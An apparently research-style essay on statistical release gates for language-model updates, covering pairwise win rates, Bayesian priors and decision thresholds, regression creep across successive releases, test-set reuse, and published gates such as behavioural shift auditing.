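AI researchers already compare responses in pairs, but they usually ask the grader for a single overall preference. The resulting win rate is the share of prompts on which the grader prefers one model's response. For example, *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) gives a model grader a list of criteria, including coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness, and instructs it to pick one winner however close the responses are.

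The grader still has to set priorities among these criteria, but nobody can see those priorities or whether they stay the same from prompt to prompt. Forbidding ties adds another hidden choice, which is how to break them. If a grader agreed with the developer's order in the worked example and broke the 280 ties at random, the candidate's win rate would be about 56%, the same as the matched DOOR probability. If the grader instead broke them by always choosing the longer response, the win rate could be anywhere from 42% to 70%, depending on which model wrote more.

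*Hierarchical Alignment* (2025) uses a more careful procedure. One grader compares each pair of responses in both orders and may declare a tie, and a separate grader scores 16 qualities, including factuality, tone and safety. Those scores could reveal a loss that the overall preference hides. Even so, win rates can depend on how the responses are sampled. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) found that generating both models' responses with shared randomness, instead of independently, changed the win rates enough to alter the models' ranking.

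The advantage of an overall preference over a composite is that the grader can object to a fault nobody thought to list. This makes it a useful additional check, but the sycophantic version of GPT-4o shows why it shouldn't replace tests of specific behaviors.

No published comparison of language models appears to use the win ratio or DOOR. The closest is *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026), which sorted models' output for a counseling task into broad quality categories and then ranked it within them. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o both had 73% of their output rated "Good", but GPT-4o had a slightly better average rank (3.21 against 3.46). The paper used the ranking to separate models with similar ratings, not to decide whether a gain on one behavior justified a loss on another.

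## What does a Bayesian decision rule add?

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that a particular candidate is acceptable, whereas a non-inferiority test only limits how often a harmful candidate would pass. The analysis can also use results from earlier updates. The probability it gives depends partly on what the developer assumed before the test.

### From prior to posterior

The prior is a probability distribution that describes what the developer believes about the true regression, d, before the test. The posterior is the updated distribution afterwards. Bayes' theorem connects them:

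posterior ∝ prior × likelihood,

where the likelihood is the probability of the observed results for each possible value of d. The simplest release rule is to release the candidate if

P(d < Δ, given the data) > c,

with both the margin Δ and the threshold c fixed in advance.

Suppose the incumbent fails in 100 of 2,000 cases, the candidate fails in 112 of another 2,000, and the margin is one percentage point. The observed regression is 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.71. A flat prior treats every value of d as equally plausible, so the posterior is normal with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.71. The margin is (1 − 0.6)/0.71 = 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so the posterior probability that d is below the margin is 71%.

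Now suppose that past updates changed this rate by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. When the prior and the data are both roughly normal, each gets a weight of one over its variance, which is 4 for the prior and about 2 for the data:

posterior mean = (4 × 0 + 2 × 0.6) / (4 + 2) = 0.2

posterior standard deviation = 1/√(4 + 2) = 0.41.

The margin is now (1 − 0.2)/0.41 = 1.96 standard deviations above the center, so the probability that the regression is acceptable is about 97.5%. With a 95% threshold and the same 4,000 responses, the candidate fails under the flat prior but passes under the other prior.

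AI researchers already use rules of this kind. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) compares methods for finding and changing features inside language models. It declares one method better, or two methods practically equivalent (differing by at most 0.01), only if the posterior probability of that conclusion exceeds 0.95. Otherwise the comparison stays "unresolved".

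### Why this is not a false-pass rate

Harrell, in *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*, distinguishes the probability of a positive result when there is no effect from the probability that there is no effect after a positive result, which can differ greatly. Arjas and Gasbarra (2023), in *Is control of type I error rate needed in Bayesian clinical trial designs?*, consider a series of trials with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, in which one treatment in five works. Out of 100 treatments, 16 effective and four ineffective ones would be expected to succeed, so 20% of the successes would be false. If only one treatment in ten worked, the share of false successes would rise to 36%.

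If nine in ten candidate models were acceptable, the same test would be wrong in only 0.7% of its passes. A developer therefore can't judge how far to trust a pass from the 5% false-pass rate without also estimating how often candidates are unacceptable, and the prior supplies that estimate.

With a flat prior, a Bayesian decision rule leads to the same decisions as a non-inferiority test. *Alternative prior specifications and extension to hybrid-controlled trials in Bayesian designs* (2026) shows that, for normally distributed data, requiring a posterior probability of 97.5% gives a false-positive rate of 2.5% when the true effect is exactly at the boundary. For a Bayesian rule to add anything to the non-inferiority test, a developer has to use an informative prior.

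### Priors from past updates

An informative prior can greatly reduce the number of test cases needed. With 2,000 cases per model and a 95% threshold, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent passes 41% of the time under the flat prior and 92% of the time under the prior from past updates. The prior from past updates has twice the weight of the data, so it is equivalent to 4,000 more cases per model.

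The danger is that the prior can also justify a release that the test results do not support. Before any testing, the prior here already gives a 97.7% probability that the regression is below one point. The test results lower this slightly, to 97.5%, so a developer who released the candidate would be relying on the prior alone. A Bayes factor shows the effect of the data separately, as the factor by which they change the odds that the candidate is acceptable. Here the odds fall from 43:1 to 39:1, so the Bayes factor is 0.91, which is very weak evidence against the candidate. *baymedr* (2019), a software package for medical trials, calculates Bayes factors for non-inferiority designs.

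The next table shows what happens if the candidate does worse. The last column uses a mixture prior, which gives 80% weight to the prior from past updates and 20% to a much wider prior with a standard deviation of five points. The wider prior allows for updates like GPT-5.3 Instant, whose eight published rates changed by a root mean square of 4.9 points, although on deliberately difficult prompts.

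| Candidate's failures in 2,000 | Observed d (points) | P(d < 1), flat prior | P(d < 1), past updates | P(d < 1), mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | +0.6 | 71% | 97.5% | 96% |
| 140 | +2.0 | 9% | 82% | 59% |
| 160 | +3.0 | 0.5% | 62% | 8% |

In the last row, the candidate failed 60% more often than the incumbent, yet under the prior from past updates, the regression is still more likely than not to be acceptable. The mixture reacts much faster, because a three-point change is so unlikely under the narrow prior that most of the weight moves to the wide one. But the mixture offers little protection against moderate regressions, and the developer has to justify the 80%.

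The first row is also fragile, because the probability falls below 95% if the standard deviation of past changes is more than about 0.6 points instead of 0.5. An estimate of 0.5 from ten past updates has a 95% interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.91, so the developer wouldn't know whether the true value is above 0.6. The records may also be biased if the developer kept data only on the updates it released, because they would leave out candidates that did badly enough to be withheld. And an update made with a new training method may not resemble earlier updates at all.

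### Sharing information between behaviors

A hierarchical model estimates several behaviors together. It assumes that their true regressions come from a common distribution, and pulls each estimate toward the overall average:

estimate = w × the behavior's own result + (1 − w) × the average,

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true regressions around their average. The noisier a result is, the more the model pulls it in. This suits sparse data. *DEPART* (2026) uses a hierarchical model to separate the effects of language, model and benchmark on accuracy, partly because many combinations of language and benchmark had only a single trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work, fitted separate and hierarchical models to its five tasks and chose a hierarchical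 one because it better predicted held-out data.

Suppose a developer tests ten related behaviors, each with a standard error of 0.7 points, and τ is 0.5. If the behaviors really do move together, sharing information across them cuts the uncertainty about each regression to about 0.44 points, as if the developer had run 2.5 times as many cases.

If nine behaviors show an average change of zero and the tenth, sycophancy, rises by 3 points, the overall average is 0.3. With w at 0.34, the model estimates sycophancy's regression as 0.3 + 0.34 × 2.7 = 1.2 points. With a two-point margin, the probability that the regression is acceptable is 8% from the sycophancy data alone but 96% in the hierarchical model. Pooling sycophancy with unchanged behaviors can therefore make its regression look acceptable when its own data suggest otherwise.

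The model is appropriate only if the behaviors are exchangeable. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, explains that under exchangeability, someone shown the results without labels would have no basis for matching them to the labels. It gives the counterexample of a cancer drug aimed at a molecular target, which investigators expect to work better in patients who have the target. Similarly, a developer who has trained a candidate to be warmer has reason to expect sycophancy in particular to rise, given Ibrahim and colleagues' results.

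The FDA suggests putting known differences into the model and treating only the remaining differences as exchangeable. A distribution with heavier tails also helps, since it pulls extreme results less strongly toward the average. Good predictions aren't enough to show that a model is safe to use. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), which estimates the quality of a language model's answers from user ratings, found that its basic model sometimes predicted held-out data better than the hierarchical one while missing the true quality. For any behavior with its own margin, the developer should therefore also report the result computed without sharing information across behaviors, and investigate if the two verdicts differ.

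### Choosing the threshold by expected loss

A threshold of 95% implies a view about how bad each kind of mistake is. Let q be the posterior probability that the candidate is acceptable, L_R the loss from releasing an unacceptable candidate and L_W the loss from withholding an acceptable one. The expected loss is (1 − q) × L_R for releasing and q × L_W for withholding. Releasing has the lower expected loss when

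q > L_R / (L_R + L_W).

A 95% threshold is therefore right if releasing a bad model is 19 times as bad as withholding a good one, and 97.5% is right if it is 39 times as bad. The flat prior gives a 71% probability that the model is good, so the developer should release it only if releasing a bad model is less than 2.5 times as bad as withholding a good one.

This version counts a regression of 1.1 points and one of 10 points as equally bad. It is more realistic to let the loss grow with the regression. Suppose the behavior can arise in a million conversations a day, so each percentage point adds 10,000 failures. The candidate also writes better code, which the developer values as much as preventing 4,000 failures a day. The expected daily benefit of release is

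4,000 − 10,000 × the posterior mean of d (in points).

With the flat prior, the result is 4,000 − 6,000 = −2,000, so the developer withholds the candidate. With the prior from past updates, it is 4,000 − 2,000 = +2,000, so the developer releases it. The break-even regression is 0.4 points, so a regression between 0.4 points and the one-point margin is tolerable but outweighs the candidate's benefit.

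This calculation depends only on the average, but the uncertainty around it also matters if large regressions do disproportionate harm. If failures beyond the one-point margin count ten times as much, the expected loss rises from 6,000 to about 17,400 with the flat prior. With the other prior, which gives large regressions almost no probability, it rises only from 2,000 to about 2,300.

An expected-loss rule, like a composite score, lets gains on some behaviors offset losses on others, so it is best used only on candidates that have already met the margins for important behaviors.

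### When more data are worth their cost

More data are valuable only if they might change the decision. To calculate their value, the developer finds the best decision for each result a larger test could give, then averages the benefits of those decisions, weighted by the probability of each result. The developer should pay no more for the test than the difference between this average and the expected benefit of deciding now.

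In the flat-prior example, the developer would currently withhold the candidate, which has a benefit of zero. Testing another 2,000 cases per model might show that the regression is below 0.4 points, in which case releasing the candidate is better. On average, the extra cases are worth about 1,160 prevented failures for each day the candidate would be in use. Perfect knowledge of d would be worth about 1,940, so doubling the data once provides more than half of the possible gain.

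If the candidate would be in use for 90 days and preventing a failure is worth one cent, the extra 4,000 responses are worth about $1,040, or 26 cents each. Automatic grading could easily cost less than that, but careful human grading would probably cost more. The developer should also subtract the cost of delaying a release that turns out to be good.

An overconfident prior that makes the candidate look safe also makes further testing look less useful. With the prior from past updates, perfect knowledge is worth only about 820 prevented failures a day.

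Two methods use the posterior to decide which prompts to sample and when to stop. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) draws each new response from the prompt whose outcome is least certain, which reduced uncertainty faster than the other sampling schemes it tested. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) keeps sampling until the interval for a model's score narrows to a width set in advance. For a release decision, a fixed width can waste data, since a wide interval is enough to decide if it lies entirely below the margin.

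### Objections and replies

The main frequentist objection is that an informative prior removes the guarantee against false passes. Developers can check how serious this is by choosing a true regression, simulating thousands of test results, applying the Bayesian rule to each and counting how often the candidate passes. In this example, the normal approximation gives the pass rate without simulation. The table assumes 2,000 cases per model, a standard error of 0.71 points and a 95% threshold.

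| Prior | Passes if true d = 0 | Passes if true d = 1 (the margin) | Passes if true d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 41% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Past updates (mean 0, standard deviation 0.5) | 92% | 49% | 8% |
| Skeptical (mean 1, standard deviation 0.5) | 7% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |

With the prior from past updates, a candidate at the margin passes half the time. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) shows the same pattern in simulated drug trials. In trials with 100 to 250 patients, an optimistic prior raised the false-positive rate above 2.5% and a pessimistic one lowered it, but the prior hardly mattered in trials with 25,000 or more.

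Bayesians reply that the middle column is the wrong thing to control. If past updates are a good guide, only about 2% of candidates reach the margin, and about 1% of those that pass are beyond it. More generally, Arjas and Gasbarra prove that if a trial declares success only when the posterior probability of a mistake is below some limit, the share of declared successes that are false also stays below that limit, however often the investigators look at the data. They therefore reject the corrections for repeated looks that frequentist designs need. But this share is calculated from the same prior as the analysis. Harrell acknowledges that the errors are acceptable by definition only when the analyst and the reviewer have the same prior.

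As a compromise, the developer can raise the threshold until simulations show an acceptable false-pass rate. With the prior from past updates, a false-pass rate of 5% requires a threshold of 99.5%. The candidate then passes only if its observed rate is at least 0.17 points lower than the incumbent's, the same cutoff as with the flat prior. With a fixed number of cases, the developer therefore can't keep the extra power from the prior and also guarantee a 5% false-pass rate.

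Another reply is to use a skeptical prior. In a superiority trial, a prior centered on no change is cautious because it makes an improvement harder to prove. In a non-inferiority test, the same prior makes it easier for the candidate to pass, because a candidate that hasn't changed is non-inferior. A skeptical prior for a release should therefore be centered on the margin or beyond it, like the one in the table, although this greatly reduces power.

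The last objection is that the developer who chooses the prior also wants the release. Arjas and Gasbarra propose using two priors. The regulator approves the one used to declare success, and the sponsor chooses the one used to decide when to give up. A company could let an outside evaluator or a separate safety team set the prior for release, and let the product team decide when a candidate isn't worth further testing.

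These objections don't apply to Bayesian methods with weak priors, which can perform well by frequentist standards. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared intervals for small yes-or-no evaluations. With 15 cases, intervals based on the Jeffreys prior, a standard weak prior, contained the true value 96% of the time, versus 69% for the ordinary bootstrap. Wilson's interval, which isn't Bayesian, did equally well.

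### What regulators ask for

The FDA's draft guidance, published in January 2026, is not binding and covers drugs and biological products. Berry Consultants, a statistics firm, points out that the agency's device center has separate guidance. The draft accepts all three approaches described above: calibrating the threshold to a false-positive rate, interpreting the posterior probability directly, and minimizing expected loss.

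Calibration suits trials with flat priors or complicated interim decisions. Direct interpretation is acceptable if the prior accurately sums up the existing evidence, including any that is unfavorable. A sponsor who wants to use an informative prior should, among other things:

- justify both the effect threshold and the required probability;
- show that it did not select favorable studies;
- state how many patients the prior is equivalent to;
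- simulate what happens when the new data conflict with the prior;
- repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors;
- compare the design with simpler ones.

Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, writes that the message to sponsors is more than "Bayes is allowed". The example above would have difficulty meeting these expectations, because its prior carries twice as much weight as the test data and a slightly wider prior reverses the verdict.

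The FDA's precedents also rely on more directly relevant evidence than a developer usually has. For Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that the agency approved in 2022, the main analysis of the final trial borrowed results from an earlier placebo-controlled trial of the same product. A developer's results from past updates come from other models, so the nearest equivalent to that earlier trial would be an earlier test of the same candidate.

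European regulators have not yet settled their position. EMA's *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) lists open questions, including which measures of error could be acceptable when using an informative prior means the usual false-positive rate is no longer controlled. It also proposes "tipping point" analyses, in which analysts find the priors that would lead to success and judge whether they are plausible. The agency plans to publish its final paper in June 2028.

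## What happens when small regressions accumulate over releases?

Each test described so far compares a candidate with the incumbent it would replace. A candidate that passes becomes the incumbent in the next test, so the standard can drop a little with each release. Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. In medicine, a slightly worse treatment becomes the comparator for the next trial, and patients eventually receive much worse care even though each treatment was non-inferior to the one before.

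### Ten acceptable steps

Suppose an unwanted behavior occurs in 5% of cases, the margin is one percentage point, and each release raises the true rate by half a point. Each increase is within the margin, but after ten releases the rate has doubled to 10%. The table gives the chance that each release passes a test with 42,000 cases per model, first against its predecessor and then against a frozen copy of the original model.

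| Release | True rate | Regression from original (points) | Passes against predecessor | Passes against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 0.5 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 1.0 | 88% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 1.5 | 85% | Under 0.1% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 5.0 | 69% | Under 0.1% |

Against the original, the second release is already at the margin. Against its predecessor, even the tenth will probably pass.

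Smaller tests slow creep but don't stop it. With 10,000 cases per model, each of these candidates passes only 22% to 35% of the time, so a developer would have to test about 37 of them to release ten. Creep is faster with larger tests because they more reliably show that a half-point regression is within the one-point margin.

Creep can also occur without a steady trend. If each release changed the rate by a random amount that averaged zero, with a standard deviation of half a point, the rate would be more than a point above its starting level after ten releases about a quarter of the time.

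Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, estimated how well the margins used in medical trials filter out worse treatments. They took the margins and sample sizes of 174 trials, assumed that 69% of new treatments were truly worse than the standard ones, and simulated each trial 10,000 times. In the median trial, 56% of the treatments that passed were truly worse. This shows that typical margins would do little to prevent a decline in medical care if investigators mostly tested slightly worse treatments. It doesn't show that care is declining, because the result depends on the assumed 69% and counts even trivial differences as worse.

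Errors within each trial speed up creep. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the false-pass rate can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, which makes an inferior treatment more likely to become the comparator for the next trial. An imperfect grader also speeds up creep across a series of model updates, because it effectively widens the margin at every release.

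### Approving updates to medical software

*Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) is the most detailed study of creep in software. One of its examples is ContaCT, a program that alerts specialists to suspected strokes in brain scans. Its manufacturer might want to retrain it on more scans, and the FDA had proposed letting manufacturers make such changes under a protocol agreed in advance. Feng and colleagues asked what an automatic protocol should require.

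One approach treats approval as a series of non-inferiority tests. Each time the developer proposes a new model, the protocol tests it on patient data collected after the proposal. An update is acceptable if it is non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one. Approving an update counts as an error if the new model is unacceptable compared with any previously approved model, including the original. Accumulated regressions can therefore make an approval an error even when each update was acceptable compared with the model before it.

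They define two error rates over a window of recent time steps:

- The bad approval count is the expected number of bad approvals in the window.
- The bad approval ratio divides that number by one plus the expected number of new "benchmarks", which are approved models shown to be better than the previous benchmark. A companion ratio does the same for models wrongly named as benchmarks.

The ratios allow more errors when the software is improving. If they were divided by the number of approvals, a developer could easily inflate that number by alternating between two nearly identical models.

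A separate policy controls each error rate, and both policies combine three methods. Gatekeeping requires a candidate to pass against every approved model, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. Group sequential testing lets each comparison continue for several time steps as data arrive. Alpha-investing allocates part of the total permitted error to each candidate and recovers that amount once the candidate's test has left the window.

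The simulations used a budget of 0.2 and a window of 15 steps. If the count policy divided the budget evenly among 15 candidates, it would test each one at a level of about 1.3%. The ratio policy can use another 0.2 for every new benchmark in the window, so a developer whose models keep improving gets easier tests.

The guarantee for the count policy has a short proof:

1. A bad approval requires the candidate to pass against at least one earlier model compared with which it is truly unacceptable.
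2. Because the tests run in a fixed order, the candidate has to pass against the oldest such model first. The probability of this is at most the amount spent on the candidate.
3. The amounts spent within a window add up to at most 0.2, so the expected number of bad approvals is at most 0.2.

Without a limited window, the policy would spend its budget and never recover it, and later candidates would have almost no chance of approval.

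### What the simulations found

In their 2019 preprint, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng and colleagues compared these policies with simpler ones that test each candidate at the 5% level against either the last approved model or the original. The simulated software sorted patients into two groups, and the margin was five points for both sensitivity and specificity, which here describe the software's accuracy rather than a grader's. They ran each simulation 50 times.

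In the deterioration scenario, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures switching at each step, so two consecutive proposals left both measures 1.25 points lower. In another scenario, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then switched between worsening and improving every ten steps. In a third, each proposal was four points better than the approved model on both measures. The table shows specificity, and the results for sensitivity were similar.

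| Policy | Deterioration: final model | Alternation: final model | Alternation: bad approvals per window, at worst | Large gains: average over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.7% | 69.7% | 0 | 68.2% |
| Test against last approved | 71.9% | 80.1% | 0.02 | 77.0% |
| Test against original | 77.8% | 74.9% | 6.3 | 77.8% |
| Control the count | 78.1% | 79.9% | 0 | 75.3% |
| Control the ratios | 78.2% | 79.9% | 0 | 75.7% |

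Testing each update only against the last approved model let specificity fall by almost seven points, even though every update had to improve in some respect. Testing only against the original model worked in that scenario but failed when the quality of the proposed updates rose and fell. Once the model in use was much better than the original, nearly any update could pass, including one much worse than the model it would replace.

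The controlled policies avoided both failures, but the delay they introduced lowered average specificity by one to two points in the scenario with large gains. For that scenario, the paper's text reports a 4% difference between the final models under the ratio policy and the last-approved rule, but both finish at 80.2% in the preprint's table. When the developer retrained one model on accumulating data, every policy that allowed updates ended with about 95% specificity. The ratio policy gained little from its extra budget in that case because improvements were too slow to produce many benchmarks.

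These simulations used simple classifiers, two measures and known correct answers. A language model has many more behaviors to measure, and people often disagree about the right label. The results are good evidence that the choice of reference model matters, but they don't show how fast a chatbot would deteriorate.

The policies also assume that the models' relative performance is fairly stable. Feng and colleagues tested this with proposals that were always worse than the approved model on average but looked better at certain times. The count policy approved some of them, and average specificity over the run was 68.7%, compared with 71.1% for never updating. Feng and colleagues recommend tracking all earlier models over time and checking that their performance ranking stays the same.

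Pennello, Sahiner and colleagues (2021) and Rose (2021) each published a commentary titled *Discussion on “Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software”*, and both raised difficulties that arise in real settings. In their reply, *Rejoinder to Discussions on “Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software”* (2021), Feng and colleagues agreed that their work would need substantial extensions before anyone could tell whether such protocols are safe to use. They added that apparently harmless protocols had allowed creep even under the easiest conditions, with representative data and an unchanging population.

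*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses shifting data by calculating an approval weight for each software version. The weight shrinks exponentially as the version's estimated losses accumulate, and the method can also move weight between versions. Approval can therefore follow changes in the data, whereas a conventional test assumes that old results still apply.

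### Four ways to limit creep

With a **fixed reference**, each release candidate must be non-inferior to a frozen earlier model as well as to the incumbent. Because the candidate must pass both tests, this is an intersection-union test, and the significance level needs no correction. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends a similar approach, with margins based partly on the original drug's placebo-controlled trials instead of only on its latest head-to-head result.

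Earlier regressions use up the margin for later candidates. If the incumbent is already half a point worse than the original model, a candidate identical to the incumbent needs about 42,000 cases per model for a 90% chance of passing with a one-point margin, compared with 10,000 if the incumbent were as good as the original. The reference can also become outdated. If later releases cut the rate from 5% to 2%, a test against the original would still allow it to rise to 6%. The developer should then make the better model the reference, but only after a superiority test has shown that it is better.

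Changes in users' prompts cause a different problem. The original model's 5% failure rate may come from short questions, while people now use the product for long conversations in which that model fails 12% of the time. If the developer reruns the original model on current prompts, a one-point margin permits a rate of 13%, even if the incumbent's rate on those prompts is 6%. If the developer keeps the old prompts, the comparison is stable but no longer describes what users experience. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* calls a similar failure of the constancy assumption in drug trials "placebo creep".

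A **total regression budget** limits how much worse the behavior may become over, say, ten releases. With 10,000 cases per model, a candidate identical to the incumbent has an average upper confidence bound of 0.6 points. If the developer subtracted that bound from the budget at each release, ten such releases would use up six points. Adding the observed differences instead avoids this bias, but with fresh test cases for each release, the total after ten has a standard error of about one point. Comparing the newest model directly with the first has a standard error of only about 0.3 points, so the best way to enforce a budget is to use a fixed reference with a wider margin. This has the same problems with obsolete references and changing prompts as other fixed-reference comparisons.

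A budget also lets early releases use up the allowance. Dividing the allowance equally among releases is fairer but requires many test cases. If ten releases share two points, each gets a margin of 0.2 points, and testing against that margin takes about 250,000 cases per model.

**Shrinking margins** similarly limit the total regression. If the first margin is one point and each later margin is half the one before, the permitted regressions total at most two points. But by the fifth release, the margin is about 0.06 points, and the test needs about 2.6 million cases per model. Feng and colleagues suggest letting the margin depend on the reference model or on the accuracy already established, which would tighten it only as the model improves. Either way, the developer compares each candidate only with its predecessor, so no older model is needed. But these comparisons can't reveal a decline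 caused by false passes, which become more likely as the number of releases grows.

**Periodic superiority** requires some releases, such as every fifth one, to be better than the last release that met the same requirement. Comparing the fifth release only with the fourth would be too weak, because a model could lose two points over four releases, recover half a point in the fifth and pass. Showing an improvement from 5% to 4% with 90% power takes about 9,000 cases per model, and showing one from 5% to 4.5% takes about 38,000. The requirement suits unwanted behaviors that are still too common. When a rate is already close to zero, or a trait such as warmth is already at the right level, the developer would have to withhold good releases because they had little or no room to improve.

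| Remedy | Main cost | If users' prompts change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | Earlier regressions leave less room for later candidates | The old model may be a poor standard on new prompts |
| Total budget | Early releases can use up the allowance | Regressions on old and new prompts can't simply be added |
| Shrinking margins | The required sample soon becomes impractical | Each comparison can use current prompts, but the total loses its meaning |
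| Periodic superiority | It blocks good releases when little improvement is possible | The developer must rerun the last benchmark on new prompts |

For most behaviors, it is best to test a new release against both the incumbent and the best earlier release, using current prompts and the same grader version. Running several older releases at the same time would show whether a change in prompts had altered their ranking. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* describes a medical equivalent, in which investigators compare every length of treatment within one trial instead of testing successively shorter treatments against each other.

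Feng and colleagues found that permanent error control would greatly slow improvement, so they suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with an automatic protocol in between. For a language model, that review would be the time to replace an obsolete reference and decide openly whether a higher rate of the behavior has become acceptable.

### Using the same test again

Reusing the same test prompts for every release adds an error that none of these remedies corrects. Suppose the incumbent fails on 500 of 10,000 test prompts. The developer studies those failures and trains a candidate that fixes half of them, but the fixes work only on those exact prompts. The candidate also fails on 2% of the prompts that the incumbent passes. Its failure rate on the test is 4.4%, an apparent improvement of 0.6 percentage points. On fresh prompts, its failure rate is 6.9%, a regression of 1.9 points.

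The error can arise even if nobody trains on the test. Each result influences what the developer tries next, so later models gradually adapt to the quirks of the test prompts. Searching among several candidates for one release has a similar effect, but here the search lasts years.

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models* calculates how many labels protect against this when a developer wants to measure accuracy to within one point with 99.99% reliability:

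| Use of the test set | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| One model | 46,000 |
| 32 models, all chosen before testing | 63,000 |
| 32 models, each chosen after seeing earlier results | 156,000 |

The figures follow from Hoeffding's inequality, which Zhang and colleagues used in their digits experiments:

labels = ln(number of possible models / permitted error) / (2 × tolerance²).

Here, the permitted error is 0.0001 and the tolerance is 0.01. If the models are chosen in advance, there are 32 possible models. If the developer instead chooses each model after learning only whether the earlier ones passed, each result can lead to one of two next models, so 32 results allow for 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible models. The number of labels needed stays manageable because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible models. Reusing one test set still takes far fewer labels than using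 32 separate ones, which would need about two million in total for the same overall reliability. But the calculation fails if the developer sees exact scores or individual failures, because each result then has many more than two possible outcomes.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) aims to make reusing test data practical with smaller samples. It also restricts feedback to whether a modification was approved, so the possible sequences of models form a tree. It sets in advance how the permitted error moves between tests. Successive models often share training data and methods, so their results are highly correlated, and a correction that ignores this is stricter than necessary.

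Withholding a language model's failures makes them harder to fix, because developers need examples to work from. There can instead be two sets of prompts, one that developers study freely and one that a separate team holds and uses only for release decisions. The separate team should replace its prompts after a fixed number of decisions and rerun the reference models on the new ones, so that a change in prompt difficulty isn't mistaken for a change in the model.

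## What release gates exist, and how have they performed?

A release gate is a rule, fixed in advance, that decides from test results whether a candidate replaces the incumbent. Zhang and colleagues' gate uses non-inferiority tests, and Feng and colleagues' policies extend these tests to a series of updates. Other published gates use different criteria. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model's behavior has changed. *SURE* (Han, Jung and Lee) reviews updates for the return of old safety failures. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) proposes a gate that accepts only demonstrably better updates. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) trains a small language model in rounds, with a gate that requires an improvement and also limits losses.

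| Gate | Kind of test | Error it limits | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Non-inferiority | Releasing a harmful candidate | Fresh labels for both models |
| Richter and colleagues | Search for change in either direction | False alarms | Automatic scores for both models |
| Han and colleagues | Apparently a search for harm | Apparently false alarms | Grader verdicts and a human audit |
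| Sunaryono | Superiority by a margin | Accepting updates that are no better | Existing validation labels |
| *The Frontier Must Grow* | Superiority, plus a limit on observed losses | False claims of improvement | Results on tasks held out from training |

### An alarm for changed behavior

Richter and colleagues' method, Behavioral Shift Auditing, is meant for developers who keep fine-tuning a model and for regulators who can reach it only through an API. It scores both models' responses to the same prompts from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity, and tests

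H₀: the distance between the two sets of scores is at most ε

H₁: the distance is greater than ε.

The tolerance, ε, resembles a margin, but the burden of proof is the reverse of that in a non-inferiority test.

It works like the sequential bets described earlier, except that the bet is now that behavior has changed. The stake starts at 1, and after each prompt the test multiplies it by

(1 + φ(incumbent's score) − φ(candidate's score)) / e^ε.

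Here φ is a small neural network trained on the earlier results to tell the two models' scores apart. Its output stays between −0.5 and 0.5, so the stake can't become negative. The test reports a change when the stake reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%.

For a yes-or-no behavior, the multiplier becomes (1 + λdᵢ)/e^ε, where λ and dᵢ are defined as in the earlier bets. With λ = 0.4 and ε = 0.01, the stake grows by 39% when only the candidate fails, shrinks by 41% when only the incumbent fails, and shrinks by 1% when they agree. If the candidate fails less often, the network can learn a negative λ, and the stake then grows because the candidate is better.

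The guarantee against false alarms has three steps:

1. The distance is the largest average gap between φ(incumbent's score) and φ(candidate's score) that any permitted network could find. If the distance is at most ε, the top of the fraction averages at most 1 + ε.
2. Since 1 + ε is never more than e^ε, the stake doesn't grow on average.
3. As with the earlier bets, the stake therefore has at most a probability of α of ever reaching 1/α.

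If the change exceeds ε and the network learns well enough, the test will eventually detect it, but nothing guarantees that it will do so within a given number of prompts.

Richter and colleagues tried the test on Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on unsafe responses and saved ten checkpoints along the way. With zero tolerance and 2,000 samples, the test detected a change in even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. When they compared each original model with itself, the test raised a false alarm in one of 24 runs for Llama and in none for the other two. A conventional test repeated after every batch raised two false alarms each for Llama and Gemma and none for Mistral. These small counts are weak evidence that the new test is better calibrated, and the proof is a stronger reason to believe it.

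An 80% detection rate is good for an alarm, but a developer who released a model whenever the test raised no alarm would release those damaged checkpoints about one time in five. When Richter and colleagues added random noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more samples to reach the same detection rate. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore detect fewer harmful changes with a noisier scorer, so imprecise scoring would make it easier for a harmful model to pass, as it does under the no-detected-harm rule.

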